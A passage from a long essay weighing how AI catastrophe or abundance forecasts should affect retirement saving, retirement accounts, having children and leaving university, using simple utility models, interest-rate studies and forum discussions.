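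People who fear poverty more than this should save more. A common way to model them is with a risk aversion of 2, compared with 1 for log utility. If savings earn nothing after inflation, their spending in retirement should then be the square root of p times their spending while working. The worker with a 12.5% chance saves 26%.

The 50% starting point is unrealistic because it treats work and retirement as equally long, so the proportional cut is more useful. Under the same assumptions, someone who would normally save 15% of their pay should save about 2% with log utility and 6% with a risk aversion of 2.

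With less extreme forecasts, the cut is small. Applying Amodei's 25% chance of extinction within the next few decades to the next thirty years would lower the 15% to about 12% with log utility. An expert panel's 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 would barely change it.

The assumption that the yearly risk stays constant also matters a lot. Soares and MIRI hope that governments will stop the development of superintelligence. If governments do, the danger should fall sharply, and people will grow old in an economy where they still need money. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% over the next ten years but only 2% a year after that. The chance of reaching year 30 is then about one in three, compared with one in eight if the risk stays constant, and the person who normally saves 15% should save 6% or 9%, depending on their risk aversion. Two people who both see a 50% chance of catastrophe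 within a decade can therefore have good reason to save quite different amounts if they disagree about the risk after that.

### When saving nothing is right

In the simple model, the best share of income to save never falls to zero, however bad the forecast. A worker with no savings would have nothing to live on in retirement, which counts as infinitely bad in the model. Most people would have something, such as a state pension, a partner's income, a house or earlier savings like Soares's old 401(k).

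The table shows the best share to save when the worker can also expect a pension worth 40% of their pay. The 3% return is after inflation, over thirty years.

| Situation | Certain to retire, log utility | 12.5% chance, log utility | Certain to retire, risk aversion 2 | 12.5% chance, risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other income, no return | 50% | 11% | 50% | 26% |
| No other income, 3% return | 50% | 11% | 39% | 18% |
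| 40% pension, no return | 30% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| 40% pension, 3% return | 42% | 0% | 29% | 5% |

A worker with the pension and a one in eight chance of retiring should save little or nothing. If savings earn no return, saving nothing is best under log utility when other retirement income will exceed 12.5% of pay, or 35% with a risk aversion of 2. Soares's decision is therefore defensible on his own forecast, if he would have a tolerable old age without the contributions. Critics who treat it as obviously irrational are mistaken, unless they mean that the forecast is irrational.

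Extinction also removes the reason to save for heirs. A person who dies at 50 can leave their pension to their children, but if everyone dies, nobody can inherit it.

Saving can also be pointless if everyone survives but money no longer buys anything people want, so p in the formula should be the chance of reaching an old age in which savings are useful. Someone who thinks they have a 50% chance of surviving, and that savings would be useful in half of those futures, would set p at 25%.

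### The abundance argument

Elon Musk told listeners of the Moonshots podcast in January 2026 not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years", because "It won't matter." In *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Musk predicted AI would surpass the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 and humanoid robots would eventually outnumber people. He expected this to end shortages of goods, services and education, and to give everybody an income large enough for whatever they wanted. He also expected that within five years even people with no savings would have better medical care than any available today. In June, shortly before the stock market listing of SpaceX made him the world's first trillionaire, he repeated that money would one day be irrelevant (Rogelberg, 2026).

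Musk reaches the same conclusion as Soares for nearly the opposite reason. His argument depends on politics as well as technology, since even enormous production makes everyone rich only if it is shared. Musk himself warned of social unrest and a crisis of meaning. His argument also depends on timing, because a person who runs out of money in 2040 gains nothing from abundance that arrives in 2050.

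The economist Allison Schrager (2026) replied two weeks after Fortune first covered the remarks, in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished. She considers several possible futures. AI may resemble railways and electricity, which transformed life while growth averaged just under 2% a year. Share prices would then rise, but not by enough to make up for how little Americans save. If AI does much better and cures cancer, people will live longer and have more years of retirement to pay for. If it disappoints, the data centres may not pay for themselves and share prices could stay low for years.

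Schrager's case for saving is strong if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology or a disappointment. It is weaker in Musk's scenario, where robots provide for the extra years too. The column's best point about that scenario is that old people will still want human company and care, and carers' wages may rise as other work is automated. Schrager agrees that saving is pointless if AI kills everyone but says this possibility shouldn't dictate anyone's retirement strategy. That is reasonable for someone who thinks extinction very unlikely, but Schrager gives people who think it probable no reason to ignore it.

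A mistake would also hurt most of Musk's listeners far more than it would hurt him. In a Federal Reserve survey that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites, only 55% of American adults had enough savings to cover three months of expenses.

### What interest rates imply about these beliefs

If many investors expected extinction or abundance, they would save less, and governments and companies would have to offer higher interest rates to borrow. In a January 2023 EA Forum post, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that long-term interest rates, after inflation, were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or investors were badly underestimating it.

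They developed the argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). Its simplest version uses a standard equation called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ.

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. The discount rate, ρ, measures how heavily people discount the future, and includes the risk that they won't be alive to enjoy it. With σ = 1 and ρ = 1%, growth of 1% a year implies a real interest rate of 2%. The economists' benchmark for transformative AI is growth of 30% a year, which implies a rate of 31%.

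Extinction risk has a similar effect. If everyone expected a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, ρ would rise by 6.9 percentage points, and the real rate would be about 9% even with ordinary growth. The rate on ten-year inflation-linked US government bonds was 2.95% in early December 2026 (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). Investors as a whole evidently don't share Soares's forecast, but they could share the expert panel's, because a 2% risk spread over the years to 2050 would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the rate.

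Real interest rates have risen considerably since the first version of the argument. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin said the thirty-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the normal historical range. He thought this meant investors could not be confidently expecting explosive growth soon, though it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected growth of 5% a year. In August the US government sold thirty-year inflation-linked bonds at a yield of 2.973%.

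The rise in real rates has possible explanations other than investors starting to believe in transformative AI. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) attributes it mostly to inflation caused by the war in Iran, along with heavy borrowing by the government and companies. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that most of the rise in ten-year rates between February and September was in real rates, so higher expected inflation explains only part of it. AI companies' borrowing for data centres probably pushes rates up too, as Halperin noted, and would do so even if no lender expected AI to bring abundance or doom.

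Studies of how rates respond to AI news suggest the opposite. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Long-term US bond yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around 17 releases where forecasters on Metaculus had moved their predicted date for general AI earlier. Yields should have risen if investors had mainly learned that doom or abundance was closer.

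In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, an average fall means that investors lowered either their forecast of annual consumption growth, by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 points. Investors may have found the new AI models reassuring, but Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations in which expected growth rises. For example, AI could shift wealth towards rich people who save much of their income, or it could improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

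*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) found something similar for the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Many estimates of it have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020. Over the three-day periods around AI news, each of the paper's four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise, and the paper calls the rest a puzzle.

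The theory also has exceptions. Chow and colleagues show that fast growth need not raise interest rates if new products keep people wanting more money, or if people mainly care about how their spending compares with other people's. These exceptions also weaken the abundance argument, because in both cases some people in a rich society could still badly wish they had saved. They don't apply to the risk of extinction, which raises rates in every model the economists considered.

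The economist Caleb Maresca disputes even the basic prediction that faster growth would raise interest rates. According to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), households in his model differ in wealth, AI automates most human labour, and growth rises from 2% to 11% a year. The interest rate on safe assets falls almost to zero, while the extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%. If the model is right, we could infer little from low bond yields about whether investors expect such AI.

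Interest rates are therefore decent evidence that few large investors expect to die soon, and weaker evidence about what else they expect from AI. The investors could be wrong, since nearly all forecasters have underestimated recent AI progress and bond traders may have too. But someone who adopts Soares's forecast is disagreeing with people who have a great deal of money at stake.

### If labour loses its value

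In Maresca's model, people who own shares prosper while those who live on wages don't. He had made the practical case for saving a year earlier, in an EA Forum reply to *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025). ScienceMon, a biologist in their thirties, wondered whether to give money away quickly, since by 2040 everybody might be either dead or too rich to need help. Maresca answered that AI could make capital matter far more than work. People who saved now would then have more capital just as its returns were rising, and could help billions of people who had no jobs.

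Other commenters doubted saving would help. One thought extinction or the loss of human control was the most likely result of AGI, and that even good futures would probably be too strange for private capital to matter much. Another called the future Maresca feared "a pretty specific and maybe not especially likely vision". That commenter expected a period when AI was transforming the economy but ordinary people still had influence, and thought money would do more good if people spent it before the future was settled.

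These objections are stronger for donations than for a person's own security. A donor can choose to give when money does the most good, but someone who has lost their wages needs money straight away. Even an unlikely future can affect how much someone should save. The worker with a one in eight chance of retiring and a pension worth 40% of their pay should save nothing if savings earn no return. But if there is no pension in half of the futures in which they survive, they have a 1 in 16 chance of growing old with no income except their savings. The best savings rate then rises from zero to about 7% with log utility, and to about 21% with a risk aversion of 2.

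Expecting full automation gives Hendrycks a reason to save less only if he also expects someone to provide for people who no longer work. Halperin thinks rapid growth could produce enough for everyone, but he called redistributing the gains "a really hard problem" and was surprised that so few people were working on it.

In Maresca's model, safe bonds earn almost nothing, so a saver who wants protection against automation needs to own shares. But shares could fall for years if AI disappoints, as Schrager points out, so a fund that holds many kinds of company is safer than shares in a few AI firms.

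### How retirement accounts change the answer

Retirement accounts offer tax relief, and often employer contributions, to people who agree not to withdraw their savings until they are old. Someone who expects AI to take their job at 45 may want to save but dislike that condition. In the United States, a person who withdraws money before age 59½ generally pays a 10% penalty on top of income tax.

Kaufman (2024), in *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines*, argued that people who avoid retirement accounts because they expect an AI catastrophe soon are often making a mistake. He thought that even unusually optimistic or pessimistic people are likely enough to want the money in old age that they should plan for it, and that there are more ways to withdraw it early than most people realise. The accounts also offer some protection from creditors and bankruptcy. Many means-tested programmes ignore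 them, which could matter to someone who lost their job and needed government support.

Kaufman used a Roth 401(k) as his example. A worker pays income tax on money before putting it into a Roth account, and pays no tax on its growth if they wait until age 59½ to withdraw it. With a pre-tax 401(k), the worker pays no income tax on contributions but pays it on everything they withdraw.

Critics on LessWrong replied that a Roth account was a poor choice for somebody with short timelines. Kaufman had mentioned a way to withdraw gains early in regular instalments, but this avoids the penalty, not the income tax. The instalments are also spread over a person's life expectancy, so someone who expected the world to change within ten years could withdraw less than half of the money by then. One critic calculated that a high earner who withdrew gains early from a Roth account could lose 47% of them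 to tax and penalties, compared with 23.8% in an ordinary investment account.

The table shows what happens to $1,000 of pay under the rules as Kaufman and his critics described them in 2024. In this example, the worker pays 24% income tax and 15% tax on investment gains, and withdraws everything after the investment doubles.

| Account | Kept if withdrawn before 59½ | Kept if withdrawn after 59½ |
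|---|---|---|
| Ordinary investment account | $1,406 | $1,406 |
| Roth 401(k) | $1,262 | $1,520 |
| Pre-tax 401(k) | $1,320 | $1,520 |
| Pre-tax 401(k), employer adds 50% | $1,980 | $2,280 |

The critics' argument has some merit when the employer doesn't contribute. Assuming the worker uses the money at some point, a Roth account does better on average than an ordinary account only if there is more than a 56% chance that they will wait until age 59½ to use it. For a pre-tax account, the chance must be more than 43%.

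The pre-tax account looks better for someone who can plan the withdrawal. They can move the money into a Roth individual retirement account, pay the income tax, and take out the converted amount without a penalty five years later. They can also wait to withdraw the money until a year when they earn little. A worker who lost their job and paid only 12% income tax would keep $1,560 of the pre-tax money after the penalty, more than they could get from the ordinary account even if they paid no tax on its gains.

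Kaufman replied that he had meant only that Roth accounts were better than an unprotected account for most people across the range of possible futures, and that other retirement accounts might be better still. This is a fair defence of retirement accounts in general, but his original post made early withdrawal from a Roth account sound easier than it is.

An employer's contribution matters far more than the choice between these accounts. Suppose a worker puts in $1,000 before tax, the employer adds $500, and the investment doesn't grow. If the worker changes jobs two years later and withdraws everything, they keep $990 after tax and the penalty. They would have taken home $760 if they had received the $1,000 as pay. Even with Soares's forecast, they have an 87% chance of surviving those two years, so the withdrawal is worth about $860 on average. Some employers take back part of their contribution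 from staff who leave early, and many plans restrict withdrawals by current employees, so workers should check their plan and the current tax rules. A worker who can keep the full employer contribution should usually accept it, whatever they think about AI.

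## Does it make sense to put off or forgo having children?

For most people who want children, a grim AI forecast is a weak reason not to have them. It is a stronger reason for someone who expects a future worse than death, and perhaps for a few people whose work on AI nobody else could do. Waiting for the forecasts to become more certain can also be a mistake, because a couple who wait too long may never have a child, whereas people can often make up missed pension payments.

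People who cite AI as a reason to delay or forgo having children may mean that the child could die young or suffer, that a child would take time from urgent work, or that they can't plan a family while the future is so unclear. Resolving one of these concerns doesn't resolve the others. The EA Forum respondent who shelved plans for a second child after 2020 cited shorter AI timelines, which could cover all three.

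### Would a short life harm the child?

One LessWrong commenter decided against having children "because I won't want them to die early". The commenter's career was not a factor, and they would have loved to have healthy children who outlived them.

Such a child's life expectancy depends on the forecast. The table assumes that only AI could kill the child before age 80.

| Risk of AI catastrophe | Chance of reaching 18 | Average years lived |
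|---|---|---|
| 50% every ten years | 29% | 14 |
| 50% in the first ten years, then 2% a year | 43% | 26 |
| 25% every thirty years | 84% | 56 |

Even if Soares's forecast is right and the danger never eases, a child born now would live 14 years on average. Whether it is wrong to start such a life is a question in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares futures containing different people.

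On one common view, people are harmed only by what leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Dying at 14 harms a child by taking away the years they would have had, but being born doesn't harm them, because otherwise they would never have existed. Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a couple who wait for a safer time will have a different child, so waiting can't give a longer life to the child they would have had now. Parfit still thought it worse to have a child with a poorer life when one could have had a happier child later. That is a reason to wait if the danger will soon pass, but not a reason to forgo having children.

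People who hold the total view add up all the happiness and suffering in the world, so they think a short, happy life is better than none, though not as good as a long one. Others think we have strong reasons not to create miserable people but no reason to create happy ones. On their view, having a child who would live a short, happy life would be permissible but not a good deed.

A "critical-level" view is less favourable, because it counts a new life as an improvement only if it contains more than a certain amount of happiness. If the threshold were 20 happy years, the average life in the table's top row would fall short, while those in the other two rows would pass. David Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence always harms a person, because any life contains some suffering and nobody misses the pleasures of a life that never began. This argument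 rules out having children even in safe times, so AI makes little difference to it.

Julia Wise, who is married to Kaufman and has three children, writes in *Raising children on the eve of AI* (2024) that a reasonably happy life that ends early seems clearly better for the person than no life. She thinks most children are having a good time by about the age of one, so even another 5, 10 or 20 years would be well worth having. Mowshowitz writes that he would much rather exist for a bit than never exist. A parent who answered the LessWrong question *Would you have a baby in 2024?* had asked their children, aged 9 and 7, who both said they were very glad to have been born even if the world ends. Children that young may not understand the question, and they may want to please their parents, but it would be odd to ignore their answer altogether.

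Someone commenting on Wise's essay called it unfair to have children whether the world ends in a year or never, since every child eventually dies. A parent discussing *Is the AI timeline too short to have children?* drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. Parents already accept that their children will die and may suffer before then, so it wasn't obvious to this parent that AI made a big difference. Another forum user pointed out that about half of all children used to die before 15. If a 50% chance of an early death made it wrong to have a child, almost nobody should have had one before industrial times. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the risk of early death settles the question, though parents then had far less choice about having children.

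All these defences assume that the child's life would be happy while it lasted. Wise says she is taking death as the worst case and hasn't thought through dystopia or torture. Another LessWrong user was averse to having children for fear of creating somebody who "may suffer unimaginably". Forum users call outcomes with suffering on a vast scale "s-risks", and they disagree widely about how likely these are, partly because they define the term differently. It also covers suffering inside computer programs and the spread of wild animals to other planets, neither of which would hurt a child born today, so an estimate for s-risks in general is too high as an estimate of the risk to the child.

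As a rough calculation, if a child can expect 14 happy years and has a 1% chance of a terrible fate, that fate outweighs the happy years only if it is more than 1,400 times as bad as one happy year is good. An ordinary disaster would be far less bad than that, but decades of torture might be bad enough, and a machine could in principle keep a person alive for much longer. The same forum discussion raises the possibility of billions of years in utopia, which would far outweigh the other considerations in favor of having the child. Either extreme decides the question for anyone who gives it real weight, and nobody has good evidence about how likely either one is.

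Some of the harm would fall on the parents. One person in the 2024 discussion wrote that life involves far more anguish if you expect your child to die as well as yourself. A LessWrong reader with a three-month-old daughter described the unexpected burden of wanting very badly to give her a good world and feeling unable to. People are entitled to avoid this pain, and the commenter who wanted children to outlive them may have had it in mind. But the parent's pain doesn't show that the child would be better off unborn.

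### Children and urgent work

The argument that children take too much time is older than the worry about AI. *Should you have children?*, an overview of 26 LessWrong posts on family planning, finds it in a discussion from November 2010, where people mainly wanted to keep control of their own time. Short timelines strengthen the argument, because if only five or ten years remain to prevent a catastrophe, a baby's most demanding years will take up most of that time.

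Salamon and Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, debated this in an online event, *Anna and Oliver discuss Children and X-Risk*. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent disaster.) Habryka argued that reducing such risks will take ambitious, world-scale plans. He had the sense that people tend to stop attempting ambitious things once they have children, and that parents have much less freedom to change plans or experiment.

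Salamon answered that she thinks most human activity is "fake", in that it is supposedly about one thing but actually driven by another. A person may believe they are working on AI risk when nearly all their small decisions come from wanting to avoid feeling afraid, or to feel busy and important. She thinks less fake work achieves far more, especially on a subject as confusing as AI. She also suspects that nearly everybody deeply desires children or lineage, often without being very conscious of it, and that people who go along with this desire have a better chance of doing real things.

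Both positions began as hunches. One participant asked for data and noted that Elon Musk had his first child at about 30, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind at about 29, and the computer scientists David Patterson and Judea Pearl in their twenties, before their biggest contributions. Another participant had assumed that great inventors and builders were childless, and said that learning about Musk and Hassabis had substantially changed their own attitude to having children.

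Lists like this are weak evidence, because most people have children. One participant estimated that only about 7% of people are childless by choice. Even if these people were twice as likely as everyone else to achieve something great, they would make up only about 13% of great achievers.

The evidence on the other side was no better. Someone had found that 27% of the scientists in one set of biographies were unmarried, compared with about 15% of the population. But marriage is a poor stand-in for parenthood, and people obsessed with their work may be less likely to marry. A critic suggested looking at people who wanted children and couldn't have them, or who didn't want them and ended up raising a relative's, but nobody in the discussion had such a study.

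The participants were more persuasive about who does the childcare. One guessed that having children lowers a woman's chance of a major achievement by at least 40%, but was much less sure about the effect on men. Many of the famous fathers had wives who did most of the work at home. According to one comment, the agricultural scientist Norman Borlaug travelled the world while his wife did everything. So a father who cites Borlaug as evidence that children don't slow anyone down may be expecting his partner to slow down instead. Wise suggests spending a lot on childcare as a compromise, which works only for people who can afford it.

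Parents also disagree about how having children affects their motivation. One participant said that it made them keener to work on existential risk, though less free to give up income or move abroad. A parent replying to *Tentative reasons you might be underrating having kids* hadn't expected such an effect, and found that parenthood hadn't lengthened their time horizon as a donor. If anything, it had made them more open to helping people in the short term. Mowshowitz thinks children give their parents hope and something to protect. He also argues that children take less away from their parents' work than people fear, because there is a limit to how much creative work anyone can do in a day. Wise doesn't really believe theories that parenting makes people more productive, "especially for mothers".

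Suppose Habryka is right about how much having children takes away from work. If a researcher's career would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives on average, and having a child who took up a fifth of the researcher's working time would mean saving 1,600 fewer. That calculation would rule out having a family, but it would also rule out any friendship, hobby or care for a sick parent that takes as much time, so a person who accepts it has to give up nearly everything outside work. Most people don't live by such calculations. Wise thinks it is valid to make big personal decisions as one likes, even if one's work suffers somewhat, and equally valid to care more about the work.

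The sum is also irrelevant to people whose work has no effect on AI. Mowshowitz would consider different advice only for the very few people who are exceptionally well placed to help, and he tells his readers that they aren't among them. He can't know that about every reader, but he is right about nearly all of them.

One participant in the debate offered three guesses that explain much of the bad temper around this subject: having children usually takes something away from other big projects; pressuring people not to have them is still harmful, because the decision is nobody else's business; and people who feel strongly about this pressure come to believe, wrongly, that there is no such tradeoff. Wise similarly says it would be "corrosive" for a field to treat childlessness as a sign of dedication.

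A few people have argued that having children can be an investment in AI safety for the right kind of parents, because the children would grow up aware of the problem and might become researchers. This could help only if timelines are long, so it isn't a reason to have children for anyone who expects superintelligence by 2032.

### Waiting for a clearer forecast

*Would you have a baby in 2024?* lists unemployment and international conflict alongside extinction as reasons for doubt, and asks what to do if waiting several years isn't an option. Many couples can't wait that long. A 34-year-old LessWrong user wrote that AI had made them less likely to have biological children. They and their partner, who was older, wouldn't be ready for another three years. The user was still considering adoption and now thought it more likely.

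Fertility declines fairly predictably with age, while AI forecasts have moved in both directions within a single year. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, in *Having a Baby After Age 35*, says healthy couples in their twenties and early thirties have about a one in four chance of pregnancy in any one menstrual cycle, falling to about one in ten by age 40.

Freezing eggs only partly offsets the decline in fertility with age. *Predicting the likelihood of live birth for elective oocyte cryopreservation* (Goldman, Racowsky and colleagues, 2017) estimated the chance that a woman who freezes 20 mature eggs will have at least one live birth.

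| Age when she freezes 20 eggs | Chance of at least one live birth |
|---|---|
| 34 | 90% |
| 37 | 75% |
| 42 | 37% |

Collecting 20 eggs often takes more than one round of treatment, and many women freeze fewer. Results from real patients are lower than the model's best figures. Cascante, Blakemore and colleagues (2022), in *Fifteen years of autologous oocyte thaw outcomes from a large university-based fertility center*, studied 543 women who returned to a New York clinic to use their frozen eggs. Their average age at freezing was 38, and 39% had a baby from those eggs. The share was 70% among those who froze their eggs before 38 and thawed at least 20. Frozen eggs are also useful only if clinics still operate and the woman can pay for treatment, which someone who fears unemployment or social collapse can't take for granted.

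Falling fertility changes the usual case for keeping options open. Suppose a couple think there is a 70% chance of a tolerable future, in which having a child would be worth 10 points to them, and a 30% chance of a bad one, in which they would regret it, for a loss of 5 points. Having a child is then worth 5.5 points on average. If they have an 80% chance of conceiving now, trying is worth 4.4 points.

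If they wait three years and learn for certain which future is coming, they can avoid the bad case, and a child is worth 7 points on average. Waiting is therefore better only if their chance of conceiving will still be above 63%. A couple in their twenties would probably have that good a chance, while a couple in their late thirties might not.

The couple also can't expect waiting to make them certain. Suppose three years of news would point to the right future only 80% of the time. After bad news, they would still see a 37% chance of a tolerable future, and having a child would still score slightly higher than not having one. They would try for a child whatever the news, so waiting would not have changed their decision. Points are a crude way to value a child, and a couple who would more deeply regret having a child in the bad case could reach a different answer. But before waiting, a couple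 should be able to name something they might learn that would change their minds.

If the EA Forum respondent and their wife had conceived a second child in late 2020, that child would now be five. A family can lose many good years while waiting to see whether a forecast comes true, though this doesn't prove the couple's decision wrong, because a forecast can be reasonable and still not come true.

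### What Wise changed and what she kept

People who already have children face the more practical question of what kind of future to prepare them for. Wise compares today's parents to people in 1750 training their children to be blacksmiths and shoemakers just before the factories came. But she adds that 1750 would have been too early to stop teaching those trades, and she doesn't want to be "a crackpot" who fails to prepare her children for a fairly normal life because she wrongly expected a strange one.

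So her children go to the local public school. The family's experience of the pandemic makes her think they wouldn't be happier at home, even if school turned out to be useless as preparation. But she now gives more weight to the present and tries to live as though life might be short, with more travel (even when it means missing school), more hugs and more fun for the children. Almost all of this would still have been worthwhile if AI came to nothing, and her children will have qualifications at 18 if they need them.

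Wise is more cautious than some of her friends about letting children use AI. Some parents encourage their children to play with it so that they get used to it, but in 2024 Wise guessed that the risk of a child falling into "some weird headspace", or in love with an AI, was too high. She expected that within a few years it might become impossible to keep children away from AI.

The family talks about extinction only occasionally. One daughter became interested after learning about the dinosaurs and used to check the window for asteroids, apparently without much distress. Mowshowitz also wouldn't hide the danger from his children, but sees no use in telling them that they may not get to grow up. Reassuring a child can be hard. On LessWrong, a mother described how her 8-year-old asked whether humans would go extinct in the child's lifetime. The father said definitely not, because if you're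 alive, humans aren't extinct yet, but the child replied that this didn't help.

### Parents outside the community

In September 2026 the same fear reached many parents who had never read LessWrong. Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment research team at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

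Molly Kinder read such warnings on her phone, a block from where she had just hugged her 4-year-old goodbye. *Parents confront a new fear*, a CNN report (Shammas, 2026), describes her as a mother of three who had left the Brookings Institution to start an organisation concerned with AI and jobs. She knew the subject well, but said, "I immediately reacted to it as a mother." If the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% every ten years, a 4-year-old has about an 86% chance of reaching 18 without one. A parent who accepted that estimate would have good reason to be alarmed.

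Kalaycı (2026), in *Ebeveynler Yapay Zeka Korkusuyla Yüzleşiyor*, a Turkish article about Kinder and other American parents, describes Liz Black, a writer near Philadelphia who thought for a long time about climate change before deciding to have a child. She hadn't considered superintelligent computers when her son was born three and a half years ago, but they are now the danger that troubles her most, and the fear is constantly on her mind. Her experience suggests that people can't settle every doubt before becoming parents.

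These parents have already made the decision, and some of them have turned to politics. Kalaycı reports that a mother from North Carolina travelled to Washington to ask her representatives to stop AI development, and that Kinder wants mothers to organise against catastrophic risk. The article also cites a poll in which 64% of Americans believed AI could seriously threaten humanity's existence. If even a small share of those Americans put off having children as a result, they would far outnumber the people in the AI safety community who have done so.

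## Does it make sense to leave a degree or a job?

Leaving a degree for useful work can make sense for a student with short timelines, but the decision depends at least as much on the job as on the forecast. Even a student who sees a 50% chance of catastrophe within a decade should usually finish a degree with two years left if it would make their later work 15–20% more valuable. A leave of absence, where the university allows one, is safer than dropping out. People considering resigning because they think their employer is making AI more dangerous also have to ask what their leaving would change.

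### The students who left

In August 2025 Forbes reported that fear of AI had led students to drop out of Harvard and MIT. One of them, Alice Blair, had enrolled at MIT in 2023. She told the magazine, "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI" (Landymore, *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*). She expected human extinction in "a large majority of the scenarios". Blair now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, and has no plans to return to MIT.

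Landymore's headline makes the student sound more certain than she was, since she said only that she might not live to graduate. Even if Soares's forecast is right, a student with three years left has about an 81% chance of surviving that long. The fear of dying before graduation is therefore a fairly weak reason to leave. A better reason is that she could do something useful in those three years. The forecast may not have been her only reason, because she had gone to MIT hoping to meet people who wanted to make AI safe and was apparently disappointed.

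Adam Kaufman left a physics and computer science course at Harvard and went to work full time at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. According to the blog post *No Fate But What We Make*, he wanted to help prevent "deceptive" AI behaviour. He could have taken the job for that reason whether or not he expected to die young.

Nikola Jurković, a Harvard alumnus who had been active in the university's AI safety club, was more worried about automation. He told Forbes that if AI is about to automate your career, "every year spent in college is one year subtracted from your short career". He thought AGI was maybe four years away and full automation of the economy maybe five or six. Landymore doesn't suggest that Jurković himself left college early.

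*No Fate But What We Make* calls this a "rare dropout wave", but names only two students who left and gives no total. Harvard and MIT have more than 11,000 undergraduates between them, so even 20 such departures would be fewer than one in 500. The post also says that half of Harvard's undergraduates consider the risk of extinction from AI as urgent as pandemics or nuclear war. If so, nearly all the students who worry about AI have stayed. Landymore points out that many students were leaving at the time to join AI startups, so even a rise in dropouts wouldn't prove much about fear.

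Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, told Forbes that AGI was extremely unlikely within five years because AI systems still invented facts and made reasoning errors. Progress since then has been faster than nearly everyone expected, which makes his confidence look misplaced, although his five years don't end until August 2030.

### How much a degree has to add

Jurković's remark also applies to long careers, since a year at university always leaves one year less for work. With a short timeline, that year is a larger share of the working time that remains.

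Suppose a student has two years of study left and their work will matter for another T years. "Matter" can mean that they are still alive, that AI can't yet do the job, or that people can still influence how AI turns out. If they leave now and produce one unit of useful work a year, they will produce T units. If they finish, they will have T − 2 years left and produce m units in each. Finishing is better when m(T − 2) is greater than T, or

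m > T/(T − 2).

| Years until work stops mattering | How much the degree must multiply yearly output |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 1.25 |
| 15 | 1.15 |
| 30 | 1.07 |

If catastrophe is four years away, the degree must double the student's output to be worth finishing, but if it is 15 years away, an increase of about 15% is enough. If it is two years away or less, finishing can't make up for the time it takes.

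The student also has to estimate m. Someone who leaves will learn from two years of work, so the fair comparison is between a graduate and a person with two years' experience. The degree might add nothing for a programmer at a small research nonprofit, but a doctor can't practise without one, and some government jobs also require one. A student who doesn't yet have a useful job to go to should also count the time spent searching. With four years left, a six-month search would use up an eighth of them.

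This calculation covers only the work a person contributes, not what they would earn or whether they like being a student. Someone who expects a short life and loves university would give up two of their better years by leaving, while someone miserable there might be glad to go whatever happens with AI.

### When the date is uncertain

Nobody knows T, and using the median instead can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose a student thinks there is a 30% chance that their work will matter for two more years, a 30% chance of four years, a 20% chance of ten and a 20% chance of thirty. The median is four years, so by that measure the degree must double their output to be worthwhile.

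But they can expect an average of 9.8 years of work if they leave now and 7.8 after graduation if they finish, so the degree has to raise their yearly output by only about 26% to make up for the lost time. Most of the work they can expect to do comes in the two longer futures, where losing two years makes little difference.

If the hazard rate is constant, and ignoring retirement, the threshold is one divided by the chance that work will still matter at graduation. Soares's forecast gives an 87% chance of surviving two years, so the threshold is 1.15, the same as for a student who knows they have 15 years left. A student who thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving within six years, and that their work will stop mattering when it does, has a threshold of 1.26.

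People who work on AI safety can object that not all years count equally. If AI arrives soon, fewer people will be ready for it, so each person's work may do more good. Suppose a year's work is worth five times as much in the two-year and four-year futures as in the longer ones. The threshold then rises from 1.26 to 1.67, and many degrees wouldn't pass it. But the factor of five is invented, and a student who relies on a number like this should ask whether an undergraduate's first two years of work are likely to be that valuable.

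### Leave of absence, or work alongside study

A student who can take a year off and return may not have to decide yet whether to leave. Suppose the degree would raise the student's output by 40%, and their work is equally likely to matter for four years or for twenty. The table shows the total work they would do under four plans.

| Plan | If they have 4 years | If they have 20 years | Average |
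|---|---|---|---|
| Leave for good | 4.0 | 20.0 | 12.0 |
| Finish straight away | 2.8 | 25.2 | 14.0 |
| Work for a year, then finish in any case | 2.4 | 24.8 | 13.6 |
| Work for a year, then finish only if they have 20 years | 4.0 | 24.8 | 14.4 |

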